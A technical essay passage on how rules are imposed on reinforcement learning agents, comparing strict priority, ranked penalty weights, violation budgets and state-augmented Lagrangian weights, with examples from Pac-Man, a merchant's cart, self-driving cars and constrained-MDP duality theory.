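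For a restraining bolt, the most practical reply is to rewrite the rule. A car can't guarantee that it will never collide, but it can stop at every red light and keep below a set speed. The car can still drive when rules like these take strict priority. However, somebody has to choose the speed limit, and that choice trades collisions against travel time. This moves the trade-off from the agent's reward to the text of the rule, where people can at least see it.

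### Weakening the ranking

On the graded reading, the weight sets how much task reward it takes to offset a violation, and it doesn't have to exceed any threshold. If the merchant's goods become ten times as valuable because they are now urgently needed medicine, crossing the forbidden field may be right. The designer should rescale the penalty only if the units of the task reward have changed.

Designers seldom know how much weight each rule should have relative to the task, but they can often say which rules matter more. Neufeld and colleagues convert a ranking of rules into weights using a parameter b in the scoring function that guides their search for penalties. The game score has a coefficient of 1, rules on the lowest level have b, those on the next level have b², and so on. Several rules can share a level. Sherali and Soyster's result implies that a large enough b reproduces strict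 priority, while a b close to 1 makes the game score and all the rules count about equally. Neufeld and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly small value, 10.

They tested other values on the version of Pac-Man in which the deadline for eating a ghost outranks the ban on eating non-blue ghosts. Pac-Man can miss the deadline once a game and eat at most two forbidden ghosts, so a missed deadline lowers the score by b² and a forbidden ghost lowers it by b/2. One missed deadline therefore counts as much as 2b forbidden ghosts, or 20 at b = 10 and 200 at b = 100.

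For each b from 1 upwards, Neufeld and colleagues picked the best-scoring penalties from those they had tried in the search. Raising b reduced missed deadlines only marginally but markedly increased the number of forbidden ghosts eaten. The game score also rose, because Pac-Man earns points for eating ghosts.

They conclude that a lower b gives better performance overall. That is persuasive to someone who already accepts trade-offs between the rules, but a supporter of strict priority could read the same results as showing how much the agent gives up to follow the more important rule. The test may also understate the benefit of a high b, because the search looked for penalties that do well at b = 10. A new search at b = 100 might find penalties that prevent more missed deadlines.

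### A limit on violations

The third reading lets the agent break the rule up to a set amount, called a violation budget. Its main advantage is that the designer directly specifies how much violation to allow. For the merchant that chooses its cart's speed, a penalty of 50 holds the risk of running someone over at 1%. If the reward for speed doubles, the same penalty allows a risk of 4%, and the designer has to raise the penalty to 100 to bring the risk back to 1%. A budget of 1% would not need to change.

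Because the merchant can adjust its speed smoothly, some weight makes it meet the cart's budget exactly. With a finite list of policies, there is usually no such weight. Suppose policy A has a task value of 10 and a violation count of 1, policy B has 0 for both, and the budget is 0.5. If each violation has weight w, the agent's total is 10 − w under A and 0 under B. The agent chooses A when w is below 10, which exceeds the budget, and B when w is above 10, which earns nothing. The best policy within the budget follows each half the time, for a task value of 5.

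Ramirez and colleagues found a similar jump when training a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages of at most about 54%, and the other six gave 75% or more. A coefficient that adapted during training met the target for 15 of 20 step sizes. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed coefficient that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed coefficient that works.

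### The right weight can still give the wrong policy

The example has a critical weight, w = 10, and the theory of constrained optimisation explains both why it is special and why it doesn't solve the problem. For a budget d, define

L(π, w) = V(π) − w(N(π) − d).

If a policy stays within the budget, the second term can only raise its total. For any w ≥ 0, the highest L over all policies is therefore at least as high as the best task value within the budget. In the example, this upper bound is

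max(10 − w, 0) + 0.5w.

The bound falls from 10 at w = 0 to 5 at w = 10 and then rises again. Its lowest value, 5, equals what the half-and-half mixture earns. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best achievable value, and here it is zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for every discounted problem with bounded rewards, provided that some policy stays strictly within every limit. The proof uses the fact that for any two policies there is a third whose task value and violation counts are a weighted average of theirs, so the best task value is a concave function of the budget. No policy can stay strictly within a budget of zero, so the theorem doesn't cover a hard constraint. In a finite environment, the gap is still zero if some policy never breaks the rule, and any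 weight at or above the threshold gives the lowest bound.

The gap can reappear if the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities and wants the limit to hold for a range of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs such a case, and the gap closes when the range shrinks to a single value.

A zero gap means some weight gives the right value, but an agent trained with that weight may still learn the wrong policy. At w = 10, A, B and every mixture of the two have the same total, so the agent may follow A every time and use twice its budget. Paternain and colleagues are right that a weighted sum and a set of limits "trace the same Pareto front", meaning the same set of best trade-offs. But in the example, the whole front between A and B belongs to a single weight, so the weight doesn't determine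 which of these trade-offs the agent learns.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the general reason, which is that an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas a problem with a budget may require a randomized one. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) likewise shows that a reward function that stays fixed over time can't express a class of problems that includes constrained MDPs.

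### A weight that keeps moving

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana et al., 2021), by the four researchers behind the duality theorem, addresses this problem with the example of an agent that moves between a central area and two posts. From the centre it must go to one of the posts, and from a post it can stay or return. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each post and as much of the rest as possible in the centre. It can do this by tossing a coin for every move, which puts it in each place a third of the time. But if both posts' weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the centre and too little at one post or both. If one post has the higher weight, and that weight is above 1, the agent stays there forever. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy is equally good.

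Their solution is to make the weight part of the state. During training, the agent learns the best policy for every weight in some range. During use, it stops learning, but the weight keeps changing through the same update that raises a penalty while violations persist.

In the example with policies A and B, suppose the weight starts at 0 and changes after each run by the number of violations minus 0.5. The weight then tracks how far the agent's total violations exceed the allowed 0.5 per run. The agent follows A for the first 20 runs, until the weight reaches 10, and then alternates between A and B. It averages 0.6 violations per run over the first 100 runs and 0.51 over the first 1,000.

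Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every limit with probability 1, and that small enough steps in the weight bring the average task reward as close to the best possible as the designer likes. The proof uses average reward instead of discounting and again assumes that some policy stays strictly within the limits. In their largest test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and it did so in all 100 runs of 200,000 steps. The test was fairly easy, because the requirements took up only half of the agent's time and no task reward competed with them.

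A restraining bolt could use this method by sending the agent the current weight along with the automaton states. Its penalty would then no longer be fixed. The guarantee also covers only long-run averages, so it helps little with a rule whose first violation would be a disaster.

### Can the risk be removed, and can anyone state a rate?

Supporters of the three readings often have different rules in mind. If the agent can be sure of keeping a rule and still do useful work, strict priority reduces task reward somewhat but doesn't make the agent idle. The garage example works only because no car can drive without some risk of a collision. When an activity always carries some risk of breaking the rule, strict priority effectively bans the activity, which may be what the designer wants in a few cases.

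If the designer accepts some risk of violations, the choice between limiting their rate and penalizing them depends on whether the designer can name an acceptable rate. Regulators and engineers sometimes can, and others can then check whether the agent stays within the limit. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints for requirements of this kind, but accept that penalties may suit softer preferences or quantities with no clear threshold.

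But an agent with a budget for violations will use it up if that raises its task reward, because the budget doesn't reward it for being safer than required. Suppose a car has a budget of 5 collisions per 10 million trips. Driving slowly causes only one, so the best policy within the budget drives fast on 44% of trips, which raises the average task value from 8 to 8.9. Adding a penalty of 10 million per collision would make the car drive slowly on every trip.

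It may also be hard to defend a car that chooses at random when to take the greater risk. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* warns that randomised decisions raise problems of accountability and explanation in applications such as driving. Without randomness, the agent in the example with A and B must follow B and earns nothing. With several limits, even checking whether any deterministic policy meets them all is NP-hard.

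A designer who sets the weight also chooses a collision rate, even if they refuse to name an acceptable one. At a weight of 10 million, the car drives slowly and has a collision on 1 trip in 10 million.
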